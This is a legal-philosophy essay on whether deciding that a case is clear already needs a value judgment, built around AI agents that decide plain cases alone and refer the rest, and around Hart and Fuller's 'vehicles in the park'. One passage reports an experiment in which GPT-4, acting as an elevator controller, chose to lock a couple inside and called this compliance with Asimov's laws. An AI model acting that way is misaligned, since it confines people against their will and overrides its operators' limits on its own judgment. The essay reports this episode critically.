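# Whether deciding that a legal case is clear already requires a value judgment

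## Acting alone in clear cases, and the objection to it

In many institutions, who decides a legal question depends on whether its answer is plain. A routing scheme is a rule under which a decision-maker decides some cases alone and refers the rest to a person or institution with authority to decide them. Courts and armies have long used such rules. Recent proposals would extend them to AI systems, which would apply the law alone in clear cases, those where their designers think the law's answer is plain, and leave the others to people. Critics reply that sorting the cases already requires a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what is good, fair or worth its drawbacks that facts and word meanings alone do not settle. If they are right, an AI system that sorts cases has already made the kind of choice that the routing scheme was supposed to leave to people.

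Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, under a one-line by-law like the one made famous by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. An AI agent answers requests from the public. It has been told to rule in the town's name where the by-law's answer is plain and to refer everything else to the human by-law officer. A man asks to drive his pickup across the grass to shorten his commute, and the agent refuses. A father asks whether his daughter may bring a toy car, and the agent says yes. A courier asks about an electric cargo bike, and the agent refers the request to the officer. In all three cases the agent has made a clarity judgment, meaning it has decided whether the case is clear. In the first two it has also decided the case itself, but the objection concerns only the clarity judgment.

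### Who proposes such a split, and why

Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2022), in *Can We Make All Legal Norms into Legal Syllogisms*, proposes that AI decide the easy court cases and human judges keep the hard ones, at least until the technology has improved considerably. This would reduce backlog and delay, she argues, because some disputes fit a formula, and judges who need not hear them have more time for the rest. She names licensing, court orders and consumer disputes as early candidates. She also notes that, in administration, Lithuanian law has since January 2019 allowed machines to issue certain orders, such as those for minor speeding offences, with no human involvement. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, likewise advise starting with simple cases. They sketch a system for consumer claims under about €10,000 in which a language model extracts the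 facts from the papers, separate hand-written rules apply the law to them, and a person reviews the file if the extracted facts contradict each other or come with low confidence.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026) that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions because they are cheaper and quicker. He worried that courts with heavy caseloads would adopt them without asking whether the type of case was suitable. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), he opposed letting machines make judicial decisions without the parties' informed consent.

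The other motive is that when a hard case leaves a choice between defensible answers, many people would rather a human made it. A similar concern drives proposals to have AI agents follow the law instead of a company's list of values. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports, and then criticises, the argument that law comes out of political and social processes meant to reflect a broad consensus. If so, an agent that stuck to what the law plainly requires could rely on that consensus and avoid taking sides in disputes about values.

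In several existing systems that resemble routing schemes, a person reviews every case, so nobody has to sort the clear cases from the unclear ones. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft awards, according to Vos's *AI in Arbitration* (2026). Stuff's *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, reports a Taiwanese pilot in which software drafts entire rulings in drink-driving cases and a judge approves or changes them. Such review may be a formality in practice, since Vos expects that a judge facing 1,000 machine decisions will end up approving them.

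The proposals also use "routine" and "low-stakes" as if they meant "clear". A routine case comes up often and a low-stakes case has little money at stake, but neither has to be clear. Estonia's semi-automated procedure, which human clerks oversee, takes money claims up to €7,000, and an English reform set £25,000 as its limit for deciding cases online. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja objects to using the size of a claim to judge its difficulty, and she seems right, because a dispute about religion may raise a deep legal problem over a trivial sum, while a large unpaid invoice may raise no legal problem.

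Nobody knows how many cases are easy. According to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), judges tend to report that only a small minority of their cases are hard, whereas economic models of settlement predict that most are hard, because parties with an easy case should settle before a judge sees it. Dissent rates do not establish the share of easy cases either. A town office gets letters from people who are not yet in a dispute, so its cases may well be easier overall than a court's, but that is a guess.

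### Three ways for a case to be unclear

A request can be unclear because facts are missing. Someone might write, "May I bring my bike?" without saying whether it has a motor. The by-law may be clear about bikes with and without motors. The agent can write back and ask, which often resolves the problem. When the facts can't be obtained, courts can also apply the burden of proof, which Linna and Linna discuss. These rules determine which side loses if a fact remains unproven. A judge may not decline to rule on the ground that the matter is unclear.

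More facts about a case will not resolve uncertainty about what a word means. The agent may know everything about the courier's cargo bike, including its wattage, and still not know whether it is a "vehicle". Legislators sometimes create this uncertainty deliberately by using terms such as "reasonable" or "fair", which courts define case by case.

A rule's words can also be plain but conflict with the rule's purpose or with another law. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone thinks the council meant to keep it from reaching a man having a heart attack by the pond. The by-law's wording might also cover a visitor's motorised wheelchair that a national statute on disability access requires the town to admit. Reading the by-law more closely resolves neither conflict. The agent has to notice the conflict, which means looking beyond the by-law even when it seems to give a complete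 answer.

A routing scheme can detect one kind of ambiguity and miss others. In Linna and Linna's sketch, the confidence scores attach to the extracted facts. A system could assign high confidence to the finding that the claimant's machine is an ambulance and rule against the claimant on that basis. Linna and Linna want cases escalated wherever ambiguity arises, but a score for facts will not by itself detect an ambiguity in the law.

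### The objection, step by step

Critics tend to state the objection in one sentence. In Stuff's version, what counts as a simple, routine or mechanical case "is itself a human decision". Applied to the park example, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. The agent may decide a request alone only if the request is a clear case.
2. So someone or something must first judge whether it is clear.
3. People who know the law well can disagree about that judgment.
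4. The clarity judgment can itself be unclear. It then needs a further judgment, on whether it is clear that the case is clear, and that one can be unclear too.
5. Facts and word meanings do not fix where to stop, or how clear is clear enough. Whoever settles this relies on a view about which mistakes are worth risking, and that is a value judgment.
6. The town adopted the routing scheme so that the agent would make no contested value judgments.
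7. Therefore the agent must make a contested value judgment before it can decide anything, even the pickup, and the routing scheme assumes what it was meant to avoid.

Some critics argue that values are involved without relying on a regress. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that a system able to tell the letter of a law from its spirit must already be able to interpret using moral or social reasoning, which brings back the disputes its designers hoped to avoid. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja reports a more sweeping claim, that a judge finds the answer in *every* case only after making a value decision about matters such as fairness and reasonableness. If that were true, there would be no clear cases for a system to decide alone. She responds by asking whether it is effective to insist on a value decision where a simple syllogism would do, given how long people wait for justice. A critic could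 fairly reply that this response also relies on a value, because it appeals to the harm of delay.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are the claims that clarity judgments are contestable, that they lead to a regress, and that they rest on values. The argument conflates these claims, but each can be true without the others.

The regress over which cases are clear can arise without a value judgment. If the by-law bans anything over 25 kilograms and the office's scale is accurate to within 200 grams, a handcart measured at 25.1 kilograms is an unclear case. But the figure of 200 grams is the manufacturer's estimate and has its own margin of error, so for some carts it is unclear whether they are unclear cases, and the same problem arises at the next margin. This happens even though everyone in the office agrees on every reading and the uncertainty is about a physical quantity. Deciding how much error to tolerate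 may involve a value judgment, but the regress arises before that decision.

Disagreement can occur with no regress and no values in it. Say the town defines a clear case as one where at least 95 of 100 surveyed residents give the same answer. Two clerks argue over whether a horse-drawn sledge will pass. One thinks nearly everybody calls it a vehicle, the other thinks half the town will balk. They are arguing about a number, and the count ends the argument. (Whoever picked 95 may well have made a value judgment, but the clerks are not disputing that.)

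A clarity judgment can also rest on values that nobody contests. For example, the council instructs the agent to treat a request as unclear whenever the applicant ticks a box marked "medical need", however plain the by-law's wording, because a mistaken refusal would be cruel. The whole town approves of this rule. The agent only has to check whether the box is ticked, so no further question about clarity follows.

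Because the regress and the charge about values are separate objections, a defender who ends the regress has not answered the charge about values. But admitting that values are involved does not establish that anyone disagrees about them, and step 7 requires that disagreement too.

### Where a value could enter

Value judgments could enter through the meaning given to "clear", the reference group, the materials consulted, the threshold, or the default for unclear cases.

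Strikaitė-Latušinskaja notes that legal theory has no uniform definition of an easy case, and which of the town's letters count as easy depends on which of the definitions she collects is used. For the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, a case is easy if there is no dispute about the relevant facts or the applicable law and deduction can justify the result, so one stubborn neighbour who disputes everything can turn the pickup into a hard case. She attributes to Hart the view that a case is hard if rational and informed lawyers may disagree about it, and under that definition the neighbour's objection alone would not make the pickup hard. Choosing between these definitions therefore involves deciding how much power an objector should have.

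The reference group is the set of people whose agreement or disagreement is used to judge whether a case is clear. It could be lawyers, the residents, the councillors who passed the by-law, or the people who use the park. Nearly all teenagers may take one view of electric scooters and nearly all pensioners the opposite view. Lawyers might agree on a reading that would surprise the people who have to obey it.

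Reading more materials can make a case clearer or more doubtful. An agent that reads only the by-law will treat the motorised wheelchair as a clear case and refuse it. If the agent also reads the disability statute, the same request becomes doubtful, or clearly one to allow. A single line in the council minutes might settle the cargo bike case. Linna and Linna describe the order that judges generally follow: the wording, then the legislator's purpose as recorded in the preparatory documents, then case law and scholarship. They warn that parliament may have amended a bill after its explanation was written. How far down that list of sources the agent should read before it calls a case clear is a separate choice.

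The threshold is the amount of agreement or confidence required. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) gives a small example from a related task, in which a language model grades legal answers and human experts check only the doubtful ones. The researchers let an answer skip human review if it had a perfect score for correctness and a relevance score of at least 0.80 on their own data, but 0.85 on a public collection. A higher threshold sends more answers to experts and lets fewer errors through. Choosing one therefore involves deciding how many errors an expert must prevent to justify an hour of work, which looks like a value judgment whatever one thinks of the rest of the objection.

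While an unclear case waits for the officer's ruling, the town could by default let the applicant in or keep them out. Being kept out may make no difference to the courier, but for a family that wants to bring a grandmother in a golf buggy to a wedding in the park on Saturday, a reply on Tuesday has the same effect as a refusal. Courts face the same choice when no rule covers a dispute. Linna and Linna observe that a judge may reason by analogy but may also dismiss the claim, since it can be unjust to impose an obligation that no clear rule supports.

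### Judgments made once and judgments made each time

Each of these five matters can be settled by a design-time judgment, which whoever sets up the routing scheme makes once, or by a case-time judgment, which the decision-maker makes each time a case arrives. When the council sets the survey threshold at 95 in 100, it makes a design-time judgment, and the agent then only compares numbers. If the council instead tells the agent to refer whatever "really needs a human", the agent has to make a case-time judgment about what that means for every letter.

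The distinction matters for step 7, which holds that *the agent* makes the contested value judgment. If the council has already made that judgment, in public and by vote, the routing scheme still contains a value judgment, but not one the agent made. This will satisfy some critics but not others. Much may depend on who the designer is. A town that buys its agent from a software firm may get the firm's thresholds with it, and no councillor may ever have looked at them.

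*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of the case-time kind. In its experiment, GPT-4, by now an old model, played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics while police and health officials patrolled the buildings. The model concluded that it should shut the doors and lock a couple inside for their own safety, and it presented this as complying with Asimov's laws. On the paper's reading, the model had traded off competing obligations, in effect making a utilitarian calculation. The paper adds that legal systems constrain such interpretation, for instance through appeals, while the methods for training AI systems to follow principles have no comparable safeguard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is more favorable to using law as a guide for AI systems, but it still lists the ambiguous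 and contested nature of law among its open questions.

Moving judgments to design time has limits, because the agent must still apply its instructions to the letters it receives. A council that tells the agent to send every "medical need" to the officer spares the agent some weighing as long as a ticked box settles the matter. But if applicants can explain themselves in their own words, someone will write in about a bad knee and a quad bike. Unless a further instruction covers bad knees, the agent must judge for itself what "medical need" ought to include. This may almost never happen with speeding fines, but it could happen weekly with a rule about vehicles in a park, because a new kind of electric runabout comes onto the market every spring.

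## No vehicles in the park, and whether a clear case is clear apart from its purpose

The park by-law comes from an exchange between Hart and Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review* of 1958. Most of the exchange concerns whether a wicked law is still law, and both men had recent Nazi statutes in mind. Only a few pages on each side concern the park, and Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks one can largely read them apart from the rest. There Fuller denies that anyone can recognise a clear case from the words of a rule alone. If he was right, and if finding a rule's purpose takes a value judgment, then the agent in the park makes such a judgment even when it turns away the pickup.

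### Hart's core and penumbra

Hart was answering the American legal realists, scholars of the 1930s who stressed how little legal rules settle. According to Schauer, Hart thought many of them had based their view of law on difficult appeals and overlooked the everyday cases that nobody disputes. But some realists knew that litigated cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Karl Llewellyn, for example, compared litigated cases to homicidal mania.

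Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argues that a general word must have some standard instance that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate or to make laws. He calls this settled part of the meaning the core and the debatable cases around it the penumbra. A case in the penumbra shares some features with the standard instance and lacks others. Deduction cannot settle whether the rule bans roller skates, because it would need the premise that a roller skate is a vehicle, which is what is in doubt. Somebody has to choose whether to apply the rule, and a rational choice will rest on some idea of what the law ought to be.

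So Hart allowed values into the penumbra but tried to keep them out of the core. Schauer explains that the core mattered so much to Hart because he was a legal positivist, which here means that he thought people could identify at least some law without using moral criteria. He needed an example of a rule that someone could apply without using morality, and he used the car in the park.

Hart also warned that "ought" is not always a moral word. A poisoner whose victim survives may say that she ought to have given a second dose. A judge serving a tyranny can intelligently choose the sentences that will frighten people most. An official can therefore work out what would serve an aim without sharing it, which matters for the objection to routing schemes. A clerk who thinks the by-law is silly can still see that a motorcycle would defeat its purpose.

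Hart's article offers little explanation of what puts a case in the core beyond the absence of doubt. He says more in the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, where he describes plain cases as the familiar ones that keep recurring in similar contexts, "where there is general agreement in judgments" about whether the word applies. Rules of interpretation can reduce the remaining doubts but cannot remove them, because those rules use general words that also need interpreting. Andrei Marmor, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, tries to stop this regress. On Hart's account, judging whether the pickup is a clear case is close to predicting what other English speakers would say, and it requires no opinion about parks.

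A few pages later Hart explains that when the council passed the rule, it had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind and decided that peace and quiet were worth excluding them. It did not decide about a child's electric toy car, because it had not thought of one. When a toy car turns up, someone has to weigh the children's pleasure against the quiet. So on Hart's account the plain case does contain a value judgment, but the council made it when it passed the rule, and the agent that refuses the pickup is not making it again.

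How much a legislature can settle in advance depends on the subject. Hart's crudest example is killing, which matters so much more than the circumstances around it that a flat prohibition with a few exceptions, such as self-defence, works well. He contrasts this with a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". Even that phrase has plain cases, such as an extortionate price for a vital service, but such extremes are rare. A routing scheme for fair rates would therefore rarely have a clear case to route.

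### Agreement among whom

Abraham, in *Three Fallacies of Interpretation* (1981), takes up Hart's remark about agreement. If plain cases are those on which people agree, he argues, then their plainness comes from a community's shared habits of reading, not from the words. When those habits change, an easy case can become hard even though the text stays the same. He does not conclude that reading is subjective, because a trained lawyer who looks at a contract dispute cannot help seeing an offer and an acceptance, or noticing that one of them is missing.

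This does little to weaken the claim that the agent makes no value judgment of its own, since the agent can follow the community's habits as a matter of fact. But it makes the choice of reference group more important, because if agreement makes a case plain, the case is plain to a particular group at a particular time.

Even when the group is "ordinary people", their agreement is hard to establish by the usual methods. American judges often treat a word's ordinary meaning as a fact they can find in a dictionary or through corpus linguistics, which counts how writers use the word in large collections of text. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Tobia compared both methods with people's judgments about what counts as a "vehicle" and what falls under other everyday terms. One of his four experiments used expert judges, and another repeated the comparison across ten examples. Neither method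 reliably matched people's judgments. The two methods also gave very different results from each other, because dictionary definitions tend to be broad and usage data tend to favour typical examples.

A definition of "vehicle" like "a means of carrying people or goods" would cover the courier's cargo bike, but it would also cover a pram. A search for the word in newspapers would turn up mostly cars and lorries, and a judge might infer that a cargo bike is not a vehicle because the word rarely refers to one. Tobia calls this inference the Nonappearance Fallacy, since people readily apply words to things that a collection of texts never mentions.

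A car is a vehicle by any method, but these findings cast doubt on the idea that research into usage could fix the boundary of the core. A town that has to choose between the broad criterion and the narrow one is deciding how much to ban. Tobia leaves open which one a legal text should follow, and he doubts that better measurement could answer the question.

### Fuller's claim that purpose fixes even the core

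Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, criticised the account of the core more than that of the penumbra. He argued that a car seems an easy case because the reader already knows roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted to protect quiet or to save people walking there from injury, and everyone sees this "without thinking". For the same reason, nobody asks whether the rule treats Fords and Cadillacs differently.

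In Fuller's best-known example, some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked Hart whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra, and later readers disagree about Fuller's own answer. Schauer takes him to have doubted whether the truck was even a vehicle for the purposes of this rule. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, take him to have thought it an easy case in which the truck may come in. This disagreement among careful readers over whether Fuller found the case clear gives some support to the critic's claim that clarity judgments are contestable.

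Fuller's second example is a rule that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. The first is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The second has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the first man and fines the second has been unfaithful to the law.

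Fuller also gives an unfinished statutory sentence, "All improvements must be promptly reported to". Nobody can say what "improvements" means until the sentence continues. The word concerns patients if the report goes to the head nurse, and buildings if it goes to the town planning authority. He argues that we fill in the meaning by asking what such a rule could be for.

The fragment seems to me the weakest of these examples, or at least the one that Hart could most easily accept.

 

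It shows that a reader needs context to know which sense of a word is meant. Once she knows that the report goes to the planning authority, she can call a new garage an improvement whatever she thinks of planning.

Fuller would say that she still has to grasp what the rule is for. That may be so, but she could do this by learning what the council valued, without making a value judgment herself. Fuller himself writes that readers must put themselves in the drafters' position to know what the drafters "thought 'ought to be'". But he seems to have meant more than this. Schauer reports that Fuller was not after the drafters' actual intentions, as do Struchiner and colleagues. As Schauer reconstructs it, Fuller's "purpose" is the one that a reasonable person would see in a presumably reasonable law, and finding that requires a view of what is reasonable. So an agent that looks up the council's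 recorded reasons is only finding facts, but one instructed to read the by-law as a sensible town would have meant it is making value judgments.

The station rule is a harder case for Hart. Fining the snoring passenger would be foolish, and most judges would look for a way to avoid it. But the example works only because the rule's words do cover him, since he was asleep. If "sleep" had no meaning apart from the rule's purpose, letting him go would not be awkward. The man with the blanket raises the opposite worry, since a judge who fines him uses a rule against sleeping to punish someone who never slept. Hart mentions the view that fairness in criminal law requires giving words the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, and this man could fairly appeal to it.

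Fuller's strongest argument, the one about the car, also helps defenders of routing schemes. He says the car is an easy case because every plausible purpose of the rule leads to the same result, so nobody has to choose between quiet and safety. An agent could list the likely purposes of the by-law, find that all of them exclude the pickup, and refuse it without ranking them. The purposes lead to different results for a silent electric buggy that moves at walking pace but leaves ruts in the grass, so the agent should refer that request. Even on Fuller's account, then, some cases can be clear without a contested value judgment, although an agent would have to know a good deal about parks to identify them.

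Lawyers like to invent borderline cases, and Fuller thinks they do so partly "to know where the penumbra begins". If he is right, lawyers use purpose to decide which cases are clear as well as to resolve the hard ones.

### Dworkin, and cases that purpose could unsettle

Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, made the more general claim that judges decide every case by the same method. His earlier work had still seemed to recognise two kinds of case, as Abraham noted in 1981, with judges turning to more difficult reasoning only if they found no binding rule. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a judge always looks for the reading of the law that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. The same is true in easy cases, but the answers are so obvious that nobody notices the method. He wrote that it was obvious that the speed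 limit in California was 55 miles an hour because any competent interpretation of the state's traffic law would reach that answer. In reply to the objection that no judge works through a moral theory to decide a speeding ticket, he said that people need not ask questions when they already know the answers.

The same book discusses clarity using an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills had no provision about murderers, and its wording was not vague. Dworkin argued that people call the statute unclear on this point only because they already have reason to think that a murderer should not inherit. On this view, a judge finds a statute unclear only after interpreting it, so the judge cannot use unclarity to decide when to start interpreting. If Dworkin is right, a routing scheme has its steps in the wrong order, because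 the agent must interpret the law before it can sort the case.

It is hard to deny that a rule's purpose could make any case doubtful, but that does not show that anyone weighs the purpose in every case. Even the pickup becomes a doubtful case if its driver is fleeing a gunman. Similarly, a cashier would refuse a twenty-pound note if the ink came off on her thumb, but she does not weigh the evidence of forgery at every sale, because she simply accepts notes unless something looks wrong.

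Dworkin could fairly answer that he was describing what justifies a decision, whatever the judge was thinking. But the critic needs more than that, because the last step of the objection is about what the agent must *do* before it can decide anything. A moral theory may justify every speeding fine even if the clerk has never applied it. And where the answer is obvious, Dworkin's method and reading the road sign lead to the same verdict, so we couldn't tell from any set of verdicts which one the clerk used.

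The murderer's inheritance is more of a problem. Just as the cashier has to be able to notice the ink, the agent needs something to make it stop at the ambulance or the memorial truck, where the words of the by-law apply without difficulty. These cases look wrong because the plain answer seems bad, and an agent can notice this only if it has some standard of what is bad. So an agent that watches for such cases relies on a value even when it doesn't find any.

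That value need not be controversial. The judges on the New York court agreed that it would be bad for the murderer to inherit, but they disagreed over whether a bad result entitled a court to depart from the words of the statute. The dissent held that the statute bound the court whatever anyone felt about the heir.

### What people do when text and purpose conflict

Struchiner and colleagues point out that Hart and Fuller can also be read as making predictions about how people apply rules, and they tested these predictions in four studies. In the first, 272 volunteers, most of them with no legal training, read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking. The owner's stated purpose was to spare customers the nuisance. Each volunteer then considered four of eight cases. The eight included an unruly dog, a dog so still in its owner's purse that it passed for a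 teddy bear, a stuffed dog, and a live dog in an extremely realistic pig costume. The volunteers said whether the customer had broken the rule and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the thing was a dog, looked like one, behaved like one and bothered other customers. This study could show only how the ratings correlated with the verdicts, while the other three were experiments.

Both the rule's text and its purpose affected people's verdicts on whether someone had broken it, but violating the text made more difference than defeating the purpose. When the conditions favoured a spontaneous judgment, the verdicts depended more on how blameworthy the person was. This effect disappeared when the conditions encouraged analysis.

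The result about text supports Hart, though Fuller can reply that purpose still had an effect. The result about speed counts against the assumption that values play no part in quick, easy decisions, since values influenced people's spontaneous answers. An agent that imitated people's first reactions might let values influence its decisions in the same way.

The studies provide less evidence about clear cases. An unruly dog is both a dog and a nuisance, so a volunteer who says that its owner broke the rule may be relying on the text, the purpose or both. Researchers can separate the effects of text and purpose only by using cases where they conflict, and those are the cases that a cautious routing scheme would refer. The first study also recruited its volunteers through social media, and their average age was under 25. Officials who apply one rule all day may well behave differently.

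### Schauer's answer, and where it leaves the value judgment

Schauer began defending easy cases long before he wrote "A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park." In "Easy Cases" (1985), he pointed out that the duller parts of the American constitution settle many questions that nobody takes to court. A president who has been elected twice, for example, knows that he cannot run for a third term. Schauer still counted a case as easy there only if the plain answer also suited the rule's purpose and the moral climate of the time. His book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) separates whether an answer is plain from whether it is a good one, and argues that words can settle a case even when the result is bad.

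The restaurant rule, which Struchiner and colleagues adapted from that book, shows how. The owner bans dogs to prevent nuisance, which they often cause. But some dogs are quiet, and some customers' toddlers are noisy. If the owner let in every quiet dog and threw out every noisy toddler, the ban would make no difference, because she would be deciding everything by asking about nuisance. A rule makes a difference only when it leads to a result that its purpose alone would not. On this view, the memorial truck is a vehicle and the by-law excludes it. Whether the officials ought to enforce the by-law against it is a separate question.

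Struchiner and colleagues set out Schauer's reasons for enforcing a rule's text instead of looking for the best outcome in each case. Following the text takes less time and fewer resources. Officials who look for the best outcome will sometimes misjudge it, and over many cases they may do worse than colleagues who follow the text. People who disagree about what is good can also rely on a plainly worded rule when they plan, because they know what it requires. These reasons are much stronger for a clerk with 400 letters on his desk than for a supreme court with months to think about one case.

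Schauer thought that a legal system could bind its officials to rules or let them judge each case on its particulars, and that it would be law either way. His 2008 article describes the deeper dispute between Hart and Fuller as one about how formal law should be, a question on which legal systems can differ. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, started reading the article convinced that Hart was right and finished it thinking that Fuller was.

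It is also unclear how much Schauer's view of rules depends on his view of language. In *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, Greenawalt asks whether a sensible account of how rules work requires a particular theory of meaning. If it does not, someone could agree with Schauer that officials should stick to what a rule means and still hold, with Fuller, that the rule's purpose is part of its meaning.

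Schauer's reply moves the value judgment to the earlier decision to follow a rule's words. His reasons for following them concern cost, error and the freedom to plan, and a town that accepts these reasons has decided how many foolish refusals it will tolerate in exchange for quick and predictable answers. Hart recognized this in 1958, when he wrote that if courts give a criminal statute its ordinary meaning at the expense of other values, "this itself is a social policy (though possibly a bad one)".

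He made a similar point about definitions. Suppose a judge decides that a vehicle is anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. Under that definition, an electric toy car that a child can ride is a vehicle, but a bicycle and an aeroplane are not. The judge was not logically required to pick those three features. A programmer who gives the park's agent the same checklist makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

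Suppose the council has openly told its agent to apply the by-law's ordinary meaning whatever the result. The agent can then refuse the pickup without asking whether refusing is good, and any contested judgment is the council's. The council may have good reason to give this order, even though an official looking only at the case at hand would sometimes want to disobey it. But the order would also keep out the ambulance, and few councils would accept that.

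Schauer would not have accepted it either. He favoured treating a rule as a strong presumption that gives way when the result is bad enough. An agent following this approach checks only whether the plain answer would be a disaster, and people probably agree about disasters more often than about the best use of a park. This is still a value judgment made when the case arises. The council could reduce the need for it by listing exceptions in advance, such as ambulances, fire engines and wheelchairs, but it would probably not think to list a farmer driving his tractor across the grass to reach a child who has fallen through the ice on the pond.

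## Whether the regress of clarity judgments comes to an end

The council could list every exception it can think of and tell its agent to refer any other unclear request. But the agent may still be unsure which requests are unclear, and that starts the regress. A critic may claim that every clarity judgment requires another, in which case the agent can never decide anything, even the pickup. Or the critic may claim only that some requests start the regress.

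### Applying a rule without interpreting it

Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a similar regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a teacher who has shown a pupil how to write out the even numbers. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. Every example the teacher gave fits "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4" as well as it fits "add 2". The teacher can explain what he meant only with more words and examples, which the pupil can also interpret in unexpected ways. If a rule could guide people only through an interpretation, each interpretation would need another to fix its meaning, and any action could count as following the rule.

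Wittgenstein, however, concluded in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the passage, traces the argument back to section 198 and identifies its target as the idea that understanding always depends on interpretation. For example, a walker who comes to a signpost goes the way it points. She could wonder whether to read it from tip to tail, but she doesn't, because she has learned how people use signposts.

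Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, gives an everyday example. Someone who wants to hand a friend an apple takes one from the fruit bowl. She does not deduce that it is an apple from a list of its features. If she did, she would also have to deduce that it had each feature, and then deduce the premises of that deduction.

Andrei Marmor used Wittgenstein's argument against Fuller, who held that judges interpret a rule by its purpose even in plain cases. Marmor's article *No Easy Cases?* (1990) answers critics who call the distinction between easy and hard cases an illusion. Ralf Poscher sums up its answer in *The Complexity of Easy Cases* (2015): in an easy case a judge only has to understand the law, not interpret it. On this view, the agent that turns away the pickup knows what "vehicle" means and acts on that knowledge, as the walker does at the signpost.

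Poscher agrees that legal positivism can survive Fuller's challenge, but doubts that Wittgenstein's remarks save it. There is some reason to share this doubt, because Wittgenstein asked what makes an answer right in cases where everybody already knows it, while a by-law officer has trouble with requests where people don't.

Still, Marmor's argument seems to defeat the claim that *every* clarity judgment needs another. When the agent decides that a case is clear, it is applying the council's rule about what to refer. If people can apply some rules without interpreting them, the agent may be able to apply this one to the pickup without further inquiry. But the agent cannot use the argument to work out at which machine, between a pickup and a cargo bike, it ought to stop and think.

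### The sceptical reading

Saul Kripke found a more alarming argument in the same passages. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he presents a sceptic who argues that no fact about the teacher's mind or his past use of the words makes it true that he meant "add 2", so "each new application we make is a leap in the dark." Only agreement is left, and people say that someone follows a rule when he does what their community accepts as following it. Legal scholars took up this reading in the 1980s and 1990s. Margaret Jane Radin, for instance, used it to argue against the view that judges can apply rules by deduction.

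Endicott rejects the sceptical reading, on which agreement makes an answer right. Someone who lives alone can make it a rule to serve the cat's breakfast first, and can follow that rule even if nobody else ever finds out. He also points out that a sceptic need not find more doubtful cases than Hart did. If agreement does make an answer right, and the whole town agrees about pickups, the pickup is as clear a case as it was before.

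If Kripke's sceptic is right, the regress ends sooner, because the agent can stop once it has found out what the reference group accepts.

### No sharp line around the clear cases

Some requests can still start the regress, because "clear case" is itself vague. There is no sharp line between tall people and people who are not tall, or between clearly tall people and borderline cases. Philosophers call the lack of a sharp line in the second case higher-order vagueness.

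Endicott, who developed his thesis into the book *Vagueness in Law* (2000), illustrates the problem with a 1994 British statute that gave the police powers against raves. Its definition of a rave depended on whether the music was likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. He imagines a million organisers in court at once, all of whom put on the same concert, each imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The first caused serious distress throughout Shropshire, and the last played "Greensleeves" on his Walkman. The judge must convict or acquit each of them, so at some point she will convict one organiser and acquit the next, even though nobody could tell their conduct apart.

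The judge might try convicting only in the clear cases. Dworkin once suggested a similar approach, in which a rule of construction could confine a vague statute to the indisputable core of its language. A routing scheme does something close to this. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replied that there is typically no line between the indisputable cases and the others. Endicott agrees, and thinks that Dworkin's rule would reduce the number of doubtful cases without eliminating them. As the judge goes down the row of organisers, she will start to have doubts at some point, but she might just as well have started a few concerts earlier or later.

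Crispin Wright, a philosopher of language, proposed in 1987 that the clear cases of a word like "red" end exactly where consensus about them ends. If he was right, a survey could find where that is. Mark Sainsbury objected that nobody is obliged to change how they use a word because one person departs from the consensus. The same objection applies to the park by-law, which does not become less clear when one resident insists that a pickup is not a vehicle.

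Endicott concludes that judges cannot decide every case by giving effect to what the law requires, and that they cannot always treat like cases alike. Many lawyers dislike these conclusions. Further interpretation may even add vagueness. If a judge reads an old statute against giving alms to able-bodied beggars as not applying in foul weather, someone then has to decide what weather is foul. How much vagueness remains depends on the rule. "Tall" has many doubtful cases, whereas "roughly 177.3 cm tall" has few, because only heights near the edges of a narrow range are in doubt.

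Unlike the judge, the agent in the park can refer a doubtful request to the by-law officer, who may decide it whether or not it is clear. Nobody then has to settle whether that request is clear. Requests about two almost identical bikes may go to different decision-makers, but this is a milder inconsistency than convicting one organiser and acquitting the next, because both riders may well get the same answer.

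### Clear without being clearly clear

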